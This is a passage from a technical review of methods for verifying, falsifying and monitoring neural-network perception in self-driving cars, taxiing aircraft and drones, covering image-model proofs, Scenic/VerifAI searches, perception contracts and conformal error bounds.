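A network's type, as well as its size, affects how hard it is to verify. The original braking benchmark uses attention, a mechanism that lets each part of an image influence how the network processes the others, and verifiers compute loose bounds for it. Akinwande and colleagues allowed 10 hours to verify each of three versions of the distance network. They proved 120 cells with the convolutional network, 55 with an attention network of similar size and 10 with the original attention network, which has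 1.73 million parameters. The original was also more accurate, with an average error of 0.17 m against 0.38 m. Choosing a network because it is easy to verify may therefore lead to worse estimates.

The image model also makes verification harder. An earlier GAN for the colour version of this benchmark has 3.86 million parameters, and the resulting verification problem did not fit in the graphics processor's memory. Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a model that has 29,000 parameters and reproduces unseen frames more faithfully, so much of the difficulty came from the choice of image model. They still estimate that finishing the colour benchmark will take about 3,600 processor-hours, or 150 days on one processor.

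Progress has been quick on small problems. On the grey version of the benchmark, an earlier method left 38% of the cells unresolved. Akinwande and colleagues resolved every cell in 1,043 processor-hours, about 1,030 of which went to the cells that the earlier method couldn't decide.

The grid method of Santa Cruz and colleagues can handle larger networks because it only has to run them. The layers they list imply that one layer alone has roughly 80 million weights, far more than the networks in the braking study. But a camera pose has six dimensions, so halving the grid step multiplies the number of poses by 64. For the sign, a finer grid would shrink only the smaller part of the bound, since 375 of the 434 mm come from the network's own worst error.

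### The unproved premise moves to the image model

All these proofs concern h(ŝ(x, e)), while a real vehicle computes h(s(x, e)). They apply to the vehicle if, for every state and every real condition, the image model can produce the image the camera would take. Nobody has proved this for a real camera. The proofs therefore replace the unproved assumption that the network's estimates from real images satisfy the contract with the unproved assumption that the image model covers the real images.

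The new premise is harder to satisfy in one respect. It requires every pixel to match exactly, including those the network ignores, while a contract requires only a roughly correct offset. An engineer can relax the premise by proving that the network meets its contract with a margin. In the two-pixel example, the estimate was within 0.05 m of the truth and the contract allowed 0.4 m. If each real pixel differs from the model's by at most r, the error grows by at most 2.5r, so the proof still holds for r up to 0.14. In a large network, though, thousands of small differences can add up to bounds too loose to prove conformance. Estornell and colleagues point out that a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel.

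Katz and colleagues respond to the objection by measuring how closely a generator can reproduce its training images. For each training image, they use a verifier to find the closest image the generator can produce, and they compare generators by these distances. This is the right thing to test, but the guarantee still covers only images the generator can produce, with no margin to account for the distances. The training images also came from a 200 m stretch of one simulated runway, so small distances are no evidence about other runways.

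Santa Cruz and Shoukry objected that learned models have no formal guarantee because they are tested only on samples, and argued for deriving the model from optics. Katz and colleagues had already given the main counterargument, that complicated real scenes often have no exact geometric formula. Deriving the model is feasible for runway markings, because their shape is public and a camera's optics are well understood, but no formula covers a street with pedestrians and puddles. The geometric model of the landing aircraft leaves out noise and everything except the two runway edges. A real system would first have to extract those edges from a photograph, and the proof doesn't cover that step.

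The 2026 pose study comes closest to answering the objection, because its theorem includes a margin. The bound holds, with an extra term, for any image that differs from the model's in at most a set number of pixels, wherever they are. Santa Cruz and colleagues also compared their model with a real camera, which records changes in brightness that ordinary code turns into black-and-white images. They found the corners of the sign within about 3 pixels of the predicted positions at full resolution. They state that a large obstruction or a change in the overall light falls outside the margin.

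Akinwande and colleagues concede the point for their own model, but they argue that a more faithful model makes the result more informative. They measure fidelity on unseen frames, using a similarity scale on which identical images score 1. Their colour model scores 0.82 and the earlier GAN 0.49. But the frames come from a simulator, and neither score limits how much the network's estimates might differ between simulator frames and generated ones. They also plot the network's estimates from both kinds of frame side by side, which is more relevant to a contract than comparing pixels.

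An engineer who retrains the network can rerun the proof with the same image model, because that model describes the camera and the scene, not the network, whereas a statistical test of conformance needs fresh images. But the evidence for the image model would also be statistical, and would take just as many independent photographs for the same level of confidence.

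## Searching for violations: falsification

Falsification is an automated search for a case in which a requirement fails. A program picks a starting state and environment conditions, simulates the system, and uses the result to pick the next test. One failing run, called a counterexample, shows that the simulated system breaks its requirement. The search only has to run the neural network, so it works for networks far too large to verify.

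### A score for near misses

If each test returned only "pass" or "fail", a search would learn nothing from a long series of passes. Most falsifiers therefore compute a robustness score, which measures how close a run came to breaking the requirement. The engineer writes the requirement in signal temporal logic, which adds time limits to "always" and "eventually", and the score follows from a few rules:

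- A condition such as |d| ≤ 1.2 scores its margin, 1.2 − |d|.
- "Not A" scores the negative of A, and "A and B" scores the lower of the two.
- "Always A" scores the lowest value that A has at any time in the period.
- "Eventually A" scores the highest.

A run meets the requirement if its score is positive and violates it if its score is negative. Suppose the simplified car starts 0.8 m from the centre line and gets correct estimates except at step 1, when it is at 0.4 m and the network returns −1.2 m.

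| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset (m) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Margin to a 1.2 m limit | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Margin to a 0.6 m limit | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

For the requirement that the car always stay within 1.2 m, the score is the lowest margin, 0.2. The score drops to 0.1 if the wrong estimate is −1.4 m, and to −0.1 if the estimate is −1.8 m. By comparing these scores, a search can move the estimate toward a violation.

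Now suppose the car must come within 0.6 m of the line by step 2 and then stay there. The lowest margin is −0.4 whether we count from step 0, step 1 or step 2 onwards, so the score is −0.4 and the run fails. With a deadline of step 3, the score is 0.1, since the car stays within 0.6 m from then on.

*Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) describes the score as a limit on how much the signal can be disturbed before the verdict changes. If every offset in the run were wrong by less than 0.2 m, the car would still have stayed within 1.2 m.

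Searching for a negative score is harder than the example suggests. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), which uses language models to look for violating inputs, points out that the nested minima and maxima make the score neither smooth nor convex, so most falsifiers use methods that need no derivatives. A minimum over several requirements also compares quantities in different units, such as metres, degrees and seconds, so the engineer has to choose how to scale them. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, gives its requirements an explicit order of priority instead.

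### Searching only where the network's answer matters

A camera makes the search much larger, because every possible image is an input. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) first find where the images affect the outcome. Their method has four steps.

1. Replace the network with an ideal one that is always right. Simulate the system over the range of starting states, and record where it meets the requirement.
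2. Replace the network with one that is always wrong, and do the same.
3. Keep the starting states that are safe with the ideal network and unsafe with the always-wrong one. They call this the region of uncertainty.
4. Search for images that the real network misreads, but only images that belong to this region. Then simulate the complete system with those images.

They tried this on a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. The car starts up to 60 m behind a stationary vehicle, at up to 40 mph, and must not hit it. Radar measures the distance within 30 m. Beyond that, the braking system depends on a camera and AlexNet, an image classifier, to detect the vehicle. The search could therefore ignore starting distances below 30 m, where the classifier has no influence.

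To search the images, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia described each picture by three numbers: the other vehicle's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They drew 1,000 combinations, ran the classifier on the resulting pictures, and interpolated between the results to map where it fails. The map's predictions differed from AlexNet's output on 8.7% of 300 new pictures, which is acceptable because the map is only used to suggest tests. It showed that AlexNet tended to miss a vehicle in the middle of the road.

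They then ran the full system with such pictures. The score was the smallest distance between the vehicles. For a start at 25 mph and 40 m, it was −24.60, so the simulated car continued almost 25 m past the point of collision. The scores for starts at 27 mph and 45 m, and at 31 mph and 56 m, were −23.86 and −24.38. When they moved the other vehicle to the side of the picture, where AlexNet recognised it, the last two scores became 9.09 and 12.41.

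These jumps would make it hard to find violations by searching on the score alone. A small change in the picture turns a comfortable stop into a crash, which is hard to predict from the scores of nearby runs.

The region of uncertainty can leave out real failures, because a module that is wrong some of the time may do more harm than one that is always wrong. Suppose a car must never stop on a railway crossing, and a train is still far away. If the network sees the warning light, the car stops before the crossing. If it never sees the light, the car drives across. If it notices the light only when the car is on the rails, the car stops there. The car meets the requirement with both the ideal network and the always-wrong one, so step 3 discards this start. The method also works without the always-wrong network. The search then keeps every start that is safe with ideal perception, including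 this one, but needs more tests.

### VerifAI and Scenic

VerifAI (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) is a general toolkit for this kind of search. An engineer supplies a simulator, the system's code, a requirement and a description of the possible scenes. VerifAI picks a scene, the simulator runs it, and a monitor computes the score. VerifAI records each counterexample in a table with the features of its scene, so the engineer can look for what the failures have in common.

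Some of the toolkit's methods for picking scenes, such as uniform random sampling and the Halton sequence, ignore earlier results. The Halton sequence spreads its points evenly. In one dimension it visits ½, ¼, ¾, ⅛ and so on, and it can stop at any point without leaving a large gap. Other methods use the scores from earlier tests. Cross-entropy sampling shifts the distribution towards the scenes that scored lowest. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and next tests a scene where the predicted score is low or the prediction is very uncertain.

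In one experiment, a car had to drive around a broken-down vehicle behind a row of traffic cones. It began to change lanes when a neural network estimated that the cones were less than 15 m away. A search over the positions of all objects, the vehicle's colour, and the car's speed and reaction time found that the network missed the cones when the broken-down vehicle was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

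To describe scenes, VerifAI uses Scenic. Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2018), in *Scenic*, designed it as a programming language in which each program defines a probability distribution over scenes. One line can place a car on the road:

`Car offset by (-3, 3) @ (10, 30), facing (-5, 5) deg relative to roadDirection`

The car stands 10 to 30 m ahead of the camera, up to 3 m to either side, and points within 5° of the road's direction. Scenic draws a random value from each range and uses defaults for anything the line leaves unspecified, such as the car's model. If a draw breaks a constraint, Scenic rejects it and draws again. The simulator then renders the scene.

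A later version of *Scenic* (2020) can also describe how objects move during a run. Writing Scenic programs still takes some skill, and *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares how well language models of different sizes write them for the driving simulator CARLA.

### Testing and retraining the taxiing network

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, applied both tools to Boeing's TaxiNet. Boeing did not tell the testers at Berkeley which images it had used for training. Each test simulated 30 seconds in the flight simulator X-Plane. The aircraft started up to 8 m from the line and had to come within 1.5 m of it in 10 seconds and stay there. The Scenic program varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day.

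Failures were so common that random sampling was enough to find them. In more than 4,000 runs, the aircraft met the requirement in 55.2% and left the runway in 9.1%. The score was more useful for diagnosis. Plotted against each feature in turn, it pointed to three main causes:

- In the early morning the light was too dim, and the aircraft consistently failed to follow the line.
- About 1,450 m along, another runway crosses this one and hides its markings. Aircraft that started near there veered off entirely, with scores around −30.
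- On clear afternoons the score fluctuated strongly. The testers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon. They repeated the tests with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the fluctuations disappeared.

They also reran the counterexamples with the ground truth in place of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so the controller was not at fault.

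For the repair, they trained new versions of the network on freshly generated images, with training sets of the original size.

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random draws from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread draws (Halton) | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra weight on the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

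Varied images removed the dependence on time of day and clouds, but not the trouble at the intersection. The last version did better there but still strayed several metres from the line, and it did worse than the previous two on the rest of the runway.

Adding counterexamples to an existing training set does not always help. Fremont and colleagues took the network that had met the requirement in 82% of runs and trained it further with 20% more images. It then met the requirement in 85% of runs when the added images were of the general kind, 82% when they came from conditions that cross-entropy sampling had identified as failures, and 73% when they showed the intersection. A training set that over-represents counterexamples can make the network's estimates worse in other conditions. Each figure seems to come from a single trained network, so differences of a few points may be due to chance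 in training.

### Repairing the controller instead

An engineer can also leave the network unchanged and adapt the controller to the network's errors. Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2019) do this iteratively in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*.

1. Start with a simple model of perception, at first one without errors, and tune the controller until it is safe with that model.
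2. Use VerifAI to search for runs in which this controller fails with the real perception module. Stop if the search finds none within a fixed number of tests.
3. Group the data from all the counterexamples into clusters. For each cluster, fit a lower and an upper limit on the estimate as linear functions of the state.
4. Go back to step 1 with the new model.

The model maps each state to a set of possible estimates, so it has the form of a perception contract. In the first test, a car set its steering to a weighted sum of its heading, which it measured accurately, and its offset, which it estimated unreliably from camera images. After 11 counterexamples, the ratio of the heading weight to the offset weight had grown from about 0.6 to about 6.

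In the second test, a car had to brake for traffic cones without being hit from behind. The first controller relied on the network's distance estimate whenever it was below 25 m. The search found cases where the cones were much farther away than estimated, so the car braked hard and the car behind ran into it. After 40 counterexamples, the controller used only estimates below 16.5 m. Some failures occurred when the broken-down vehicle was nearly the same colour as the cones.

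The learned model is much weaker evidence than the contracts that DaRePC fits to tens of thousands of samples. Outside the clusters, the model assumes that perception is exact, so the controller is safe only against the kinds of error that the search found. The controller is also tuned to one version of the network, so retraining the network would mean repeating the loop.

### Falsifying the system or the contract

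All these searches look for a run in which the whole system breaks its requirement. An engineer can instead search for a single state and condition in which the estimate falls outside the contract. If the contract is a ball of radius r, the score becomes r minus the estimate's distance from the centre. Each test takes one image instead of a 30-second simulation and needs no controller.

The run in the first table violates the perception contract but meets the lane requirement. At step 1 the car was at 0.4 m and the estimate was −1.2 m, an error of 1.6 m. The contract allows 0.4 m, so its score is 0.4 − 1.6 = −1.2, while the lane requirement still scored 0.2. The braking study has similar cases. AlexNet misread the picture when the car started at 25 mph and 45 m, but the car stopped with 7.67 m to spare. Another classifier, Inception-v3, missed a vehicle 4.88 m ahead, a distance at which the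 braking system uses only radar.

If the contract is correct and a run that starts in the invariant ends in an accident, the soundness theorem implies that some estimate in the run violated the contract or that the vehicle model was wrong. An engineer can therefore replay the counterexample and compare each estimate with M(x) to find the first violation. If there is none, the vehicle model is wrong, and testing the network alone would not have revealed the error.

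Falsifying the contract tends to produce many violations that do no harm. *MoDitector* (2025) added random noise to the outputs of a driving system's perception, prediction and planning modules, and moderate noise made at most 17% of runs fail. This rate probably understates the danger of real perception errors, which often stay in the same direction for many frames. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a run in which the driving system Apollo detected a pedestrian, lost track of them for a few frames and planned a new path without accounting for them. By the time it detected the pedestrian again, it was too late to avoid a collision.

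Contracts can also cover whole runs. In *ScenicProver* (2025), an engineer writes an assumption and a guarantee about an entire Scenic simulation, and a run violates the contract only if the assumption holds and the guarantee fails. The same simulations can then test both the contract and the system.

### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no counterexample shows only that the runs it tried were safe. Ghosh and colleagues say this about their own repaired controllers. The zero-failure bound doesn't apply to a guided search, because the search picks each test based on the results of earlier ones.

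Guided search can find failures that random sampling misses. Ghosh and colleagues report that the first counterexamples in the lane-keeping test did not occur in uniformly random data. But guided search helps only if the score falls as the search approaches a failure. Suppose a network fails in one ten-thousandth of the search space and is accurate right up to the edge of that region. A thousand random tests will miss the region about 90% of the time, and a guided search may do no better because the score doesn't change near the failure. The search also varies only the parameters the engineer included. If the colour of the broken-down vehicle had been fixed at white, no amount of testing would have revealed the problem with orange.

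*Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) checks steering networks with both simulated drives and formal verification, and reports that verification may be detecting failures that occur between the simulated conditions. An engineer without such a proof can at least test the falsification search by running it with the same budget on a version with a known fault, such as the TaxiNet network that makes errors when there are shadows. If the search misses that fault, finding no violations in the new version is weak evidence that there are none.

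### Searching with generated images

A failure in a simulator may come from its unrealistic images, so recent tools generate photorealistic ones. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) tests four lane-keeping networks on simulator images that it alters during the drive, pausing the simulation while it generates each one. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) also searches over traffic, making other vehicles behave adversarially while a generator trained on real street scenes produces the camera images. It tests two driving networks, UniAD and VAD, in a loop that runs twice a second. At that rate, a car at 20 m/s travels 10 m between images, so the tests may miss or exaggerate errors that depend on fast reactions.

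Image generation is getting faster. *ZYT-World* (2026) describes a world model, a network that predicts the next camera images from earlier ones and the car's planned movement. It generates each frame for seven cameras in a single step and is designed to keep up with the driving system in real time. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) instead alters single images to make vision networks fail, and reports that people rated the results up to 90% more realistic than those of earlier methods.

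With generated images, the simulator's true state may not match the picture. If the generator moves a lane line by 0.2 m while adding snow, a perfect network will appear to be wrong by 0.2 m, which is half the error the 0.4 m contract allows. The 2024 study discarded kinds of scenery that changed the correct driving action, but a 0.2 m shift might pass such a filter.

A system may also fail in a generated world in ways that it would not in the real one. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tests for this by running the same policy from matching starting conditions in a world model and in a reference environment, which is a simulator or a physical robot. It then compares the type of failure and the stage of the task at which it occurs.

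## Using a contract while the system runs

A car on the road can't check its estimates against M(x), because its true state x is unknown. The car can still use a contract if the engineer inverts the contract to map each estimate to the true states that could have produced it.

### From an estimate to the possible states

Miao and colleagues call the inverted contract a preimage and define it as

M⁻¹(z) = {x : z ∈ M(x)}

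M⁻¹(z) contains every state in which the contract allows the estimate z. If the perception module conforms to M, the true state is always in this set. Under the 0.4 m contract, an estimate of 0.5 m means the simplified car is between 0.1 and 0.9 m from the centre line.

A contract that works well in a safety proof can be useless when inverted. The loosest contract for the simplified car allows estimates from 2d − 2.4 to 2d + 2.4, where d is the offset, so an estimate z only shows that the offset lies between ½z − 1.2 and ½z + 1.2. If z is 0, the range is −1.2 to 1.2 m, which the invariant already guarantees. The contract used in operation should therefore fit the network's actual errors as tightly as possible, even though the one used in the proof should be as loose as the controller allows.

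Like the monitors built from weakest assumptions, an inverted contract can reveal some violations without the ground truth. Suppose the estimate is 0.2 m, so the car is between −0.2 and 0.6 m. The controller then moves the car by −0.1 m, which puts it between −0.3 and 0.5 m. If the next estimate is 1.0 m, the car should be between 0.6 and 1.4 m. The two ranges don't overlap, so at least one of the estimates must have violated the contract, provided the model of the car is right.

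This check does not detect a constant error. If the network always adds 1 m, each estimate is exactly half the previous one, as it would be with perfect perception, but the car settles 1 m from the line. If a network reads three lanes as two in every frame, the error is similarly hard to detect from its estimates alone.

### An inverse contract for a landing drone

*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* skips the forward contract and learns the inverse from data. The drone in its experiments has its own state x from a motion capture system, but has to estimate the position y of a landing pad by camera. An inverse perception contract is a map A that takes x and the estimate ŷ and returns a set of possible true positions. Its error is the probability that the true position is not in the set:

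Pr(y ∉ A(x, ŷ)), for x, y and ŷ drawn from a distribution D

The set is an ellipsoid. A small neural network computes its centre (three numbers) and its shape (nine numbers) from x and ŷ. The training loss has one term that penalises samples whose true position lies outside the ellipsoid or just inside its surface, and another that penalises the ellipsoid's volume. Without the second term, the network could minimise the loss by always returning an enormous ellipsoid.

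In this study, the contract is a neural network, while the perception module is ordinary code that finds a printed marker on the pad and computes its position. Most of the error comes from timing, because the drone combines a camera image with a position from the motion capture system, and the two aren't synchronised.

The drone has to switch off its motors inside a box 10 cm wide, 10 cm long and 5 cm high around the pad's position. It lands as follows:

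1. Photograph the marker, estimate the pad's position and compute the ellipsoid.
2. If the ellipsoid fits into a box of the required size, fly to the centre of its top and switch off the motors. If the true position is in the ellipsoid, this point is within the permitted box.
3. If it doesn't fit, fly towards its centre, stop at its surface and return to step 1. Stopping there keeps the drone from hitting a pad that could be anywhere inside.

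With the learned contract, the drone landed correctly in all ten trials. A version that always trusted the first measurement failed in nine. The difference is very unlikely to be chance, but at 90% confidence, ten successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 20%.

The contract describes one configuration of the camera, and its measured error was 0.19% with the settings used for training. Sun and colleagues then changed one software setting, increasing the number of images that the camera software stores, which makes the images older. As they increased it, the error rose to 0.93%, 2.05%, 4.07% and finally 11.05%.

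Even the 0.19% figure is hard to interpret. The paper reports about 300 measurements per test, but one miss in 300 is 0.33%, so that test must have been larger. The figure is also an average over all measurements, whereas the drone lands only after a measurement with a small ellipsoid. If one measurement in ten gave a small ellipsoid and all the misses were among those, the error at landing would be 1.9%. The paper also proves a general bound on the error, but one of its terms grows with the ratio of network parameters to samples. With about 11,000 parameters and 5,000 samples, this term probably exceeds 1, in which case the bound guarantees nothing.

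### Acting on the riskiest possible state

The drone can take another picture, but a car following another car can't wait for a better estimate. Miao and colleagues therefore choose one state from the set and let the existing controller act on it. Their car keeps its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead. At each step, the correction works as follows:

1. LaneNet and the object detector YOLO, with the help of a depth camera, estimate the car's heading, its offset from the lane centre and the gap to the vehicle ahead.
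2. A second network returns a set of states that could have led to these estimates.
3. The program discards the states outside the invariant R and picks the riskiest of the rest, according to a risk function J.
4. It computes the correct percept for this state and passes it to the unchanged controller.

The second network is a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. Every query draws new weights, so repeated queries with the same estimate return different states. Miao and colleagues trained it offline on 5,000 state-estimate pairs from three hours of simulated driving in 20 kinds of weather.

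The risk function must order states so that any command that keeps one state within R also keeps every less risky state within R. This holds naturally for the gap to the vehicle ahead, since braking hard enough for a gap of 20 m is also hard enough for 30 m. The safety proof follows from this condition. If the set contains the true state, the chosen state is at least as risky as the true one. The controller's command is safe for the chosen state, so it is also safe for the true state.

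Steering fits this condition less well. Suppose the simplified car's true offset is 1.0 m and the set of possible states reaches from −1.1 to 1.0 m. With |d| as the risk, the program picks −1.1 m. The controller's command, which would be safe at that offset, is unsafe at the true one because it moves the car 0.55 m in the wrong direction, to 1.55 m. The scheme therefore works for steering only when the set is narrow enough that one command is safe for every state in it.

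In the CARLA driving simulator, Miao and colleagues combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers into 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all 54 with perfect perception, in nine with the networks alone, and in 42 with the correction. The nine were all in clear weather.

| Steering controller | Scenarios unsafe without correction | Of these, safe with correction |
|---|---|---|
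| Pure pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Kinematic | 15 | 15 |

In the 33 rescued scenarios, the car took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, so the correction didn't work simply by making the car drive very slowly. The study doesn't compare the correction with a simpler one, such as subtracting a fixed margin from every estimated gap, so it's unclear how much the Bayesian network contributes.

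Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to states that the set didn't contain. On data held back from training, the set contained the true state in 91.2% of cases, and the proof requires 100%. But nine of the 12 failures occurred with the pure pursuit controller, although all three controllers used the same networks on the same roads in the same weather. Perhaps pure pursuit drives the car into states that the Bayesian network covers badly, or the risk condition fails for that controller. Either way, the correction's reliability depends on the controller, so the 73% recovery rate may not hold for another one.

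### Controllers that withstand a stated error

Another approach is to design the controller so that it is safe for any error up to a limit ε. If the simplified car's controller sets the sideways speed u directly, it can keep the car from crossing the 1.2 m limit on the right by obeying the rule u ≤ k(1.2 − d), where k is a constant. The maximum speed towards the limit falls as the car gets closer, reaching zero at the limit. The margin 1.2 − d is an example of a control barrier function, a function that is positive inside the safe region and that the controller must not let fall too fast.

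The controller doesn't have d, but it has an estimate z, and d is at most z + ε. The rule becomes

u ≤ k(1.2 − z − ε)

With k = 1 per second, ε = 0.4 m and an estimate of 0.5 m, the car may move outwards at up to 0.3 m/s, compared with 0.7 m/s under the old rule. At an estimate of 1.0 m, it has to move back at 0.2 m/s or more, although the old rule would still let it drift outwards.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, generalise this rule to nonlinear systems. They evaluate the usual condition at the estimated state and subtract ε times a sum of constants that limit how fast each part of the condition can change with the state. One of the constants is multiplied by the size of the command, because a large command does more harm when the state estimate is wrong. An optimiser then finds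 the command closest to the ordinary controller's that satisfies this stricter condition.

A large error can leave no permitted command. If the simplified car is at the limit and the estimate is 1.6 m, the rule requires it to move back at 0.8 m/s, which is impossible if it can move sideways at only 0.5 m/s. Dean and colleagues calculate, for each state, the largest error that still leaves a permitted command. This limit on perception error is derived from the controller and is much like the radius of a ball in a perception contract.

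In one test on a simulated Segway, the measured pitch angle was always 0.2 too low. The Segway left the safe region under the ordinary rule and stayed inside under the robust one. In a second test, a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the position and pitch, with the same outcome. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, just above the assumed limit of 0.2, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover that run.

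The value of ε may itself depend on what the controller does. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, treat this for linear systems. They assume that the error is at most R at the positions in the training data and grows by at most S for each metre away from them. Let D be the car's greatest distance from the training data, D₀ what that distance would be with perfect perception, and K the distance that each metre of error adds. Then

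e ≤ R + S·D and D ≤ D₀ + K·e

Substituting the second into the first gives

e ≤ (R + S·D₀) / (1 − S·K), provided that S·K < 1

The printed theorem omits the S before D₀, which makes the bound too low when S is greater than 1. For the simplified car, K is 1. If the car starts on the centre line, its training images come from that line, R is 0.1 m and S is 0.5, then the error never exceeds 0.2 m and the car stays within 0.2 m of the line. If S is 1, there is no bound. A network that always returns 0 has this slope, and a car that relies on it never corrects its course.

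Engineers can't do much about S after training the network, but they can choose a controller with a small K. In simulation, with a dashboard camera and 200 runs per setting, controllers designed this way kept the vehicle close to the training data. Standard controllers, which ignored the link between position and error, drove the vehicle away from that data until perception failed. However, a controller that reacts less to measurement errors also follows its path less closely. The theory also assumes one fixed image for each state, so it doesn't cover a change in the weather.

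### Treating the error as an opponent

An engineer can calculate which errors an existing controller can tolerate. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) imagine an opponent who picks the worst error within fixed limits at every instant. Their program works backwards in time on a grid of states and computes the smallest safety margin the opponent can force from each state. If a state's margin is positive, no sequence of errors within the limits leads to failure from that state.

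One study set limits on perception errors for an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the centre line for 20 seconds. The limits contained a chosen share of the network's errors on simulated test images. The aircraft was provably safe for limits that contained up to 99.68% of the errors. At 99.7%, the controller failed with its original two gains but passed with other settings. A high gain on position made the aircraft overcorrect after a wrong estimate and leave the runway. A high gain on heading let it drift off while it appeared to be aligned.

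Random simulation is a poor substitute for this calculation because random errors largely cancel out, while an opponent's errors all push the system in the same direction. For a rover avoiding obstacles, Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from every grid state and still missed many of the unsafe states.

Such a calculation can also produce an operating rule, as it did for the rover. At night, the rover's position error grows by 0.1 m for every second it drives without headlights. Switching them on resets the error but uses energy. Lin and colleagues used the grid to compute how long the rover can safely drive without them in each state, and it switches them on only when that time runs out. The guarantee holds if the assumed growth rate is right.

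### Getting the error limit by conformal prediction

All these methods need a limit on the error, and conformal prediction derives one from data without assuming anything about the shape of the error distribution. It has three steps:

1. Run the network on n images that it was not trained on, and record the size of each error.
2. Sort the errors and take the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
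3. In operation, treat every state within this distance of the estimate as possible.

With 99 recorded errors and α = 0.1, the limit is the 90th smallest. A new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so the probability that it is within the limit is at least 90%. This holds whenever the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 errors is equally likely, as is the case for independent samples from one distribution.

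In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) use such sets to restrict the actions of an aircraft that taxis by camera. They first compute a shield assuming perfect perception. It permits an action in a state if, with the best choices afterwards, the probability of an accident within a set number of steps is at most λ. In operation, the network returns a set of states that contains the true one with probability 1 − α, and the aircraft may take only actions that the shield permits in every state in the set.

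The probabilities accumulate as in the bound of Watson and colleagues. Even with perfect perception, λ = 0.01 gives a bound of 26% for a run of 30 steps. For an aircraft that uses a camera, Scarbro and colleagues want to show that each permitted action is safe with probability 1 − α if perception is perfect from then on. This does not follow easily, because the calibration images were collected beforehand and do not come from the distribution that the shielded aircraft produces.

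Exchangeability is hard to justify in a closed loop for the same reasons that conformance testing is difficult there, because video frames aren't independent and the controller determines which images come next. Using the conformal error limit in the controller also changes how the car drives, and so which states it reaches. Dean and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that any statistical guarantee for a new controller has to account for this shift.

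Suppose the network's error is always 0.1 m plus 0.3 times the offset, and a careful driver who stays within 0.5 m of the line collects the calibration data. The largest recorded error is 0.25 m. A controller that uses 0.25 m as the error limit lets the car go out to 1.2 − 0.25 = 0.95 m, where the error is 0.385 m. The limit fails because using it lets the car go beyond the offsets in the calibration data.

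The engineer can collect new data with the new controller and repeat the calibration. Over successive rounds, the limit on the offset goes from 0.95 to 0.815 to about 0.856 m and converges to about 0.85 m. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) proposes a similar loop for vehicles that plan around each other, with some smoothing between rounds. The loop in the example converges because the error grows by less than a metre per metre of offset, which is the condition S·K < 1 in another form. If the error grew by more than a metre per metre, the limits would swing further apart each round.

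Another remedy is to widen the limit. If the probability of any event changes by at most three percentage points between calibration and operation, a limit that holds 98% of the time in calibration still holds at least 95% of the time in operation. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) divides the inputs into regions and widens the limit in each according to the region's size and how fast the error distribution can change across it. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, 2026) uses a generative model to produce data for changed surroundings, and widens the limit to allow for the difference between the model and reality. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey, recommends similar widening for limits calibrated in simulation. Each method needs a bound on the size of the shift, which nobody can measure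 beforehand for a car entering unfamiliar weather.

### What to do when the alarm goes off

When a monitor detects that the possible states are too widely spread, or that the image is too unlike the training data, it has to trigger a response. The drone takes another measurement, and the rover switches on its lights. More drastic responses are to brake, switch to a controller that doesn't use the camera, or hand over to a person.

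The last two are often less safe than they look. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) criticise earlier work for assuming that a safe fallback is always available. Their example is a delivery drone that lands as soon as its camera becomes unreliable, and comes down in a tree or on a road. They define a recovery set as a set of states in which the vehicle can stay safe without the camera, such as standing still on an empty field. At every step in normal operation, their controller plans a fallback and permits only commands that leave the drone able to reach a recovery set within a fixed number of steps, using only its other sensors.

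To decide when to trigger the fallback, Sinha and colleagues choose how much perception error the normal controller can tolerate and calibrate an anomaly score to detect larger errors. A larger tolerance triggers the fallback less often but requires the vehicle to be more cautious all the time. The calibration covers a whole run instead of a single image, and it works even with a poor anomaly score, which only leads to more false alarms. But it needs example runs from the new conditions, including some in which perception fails.

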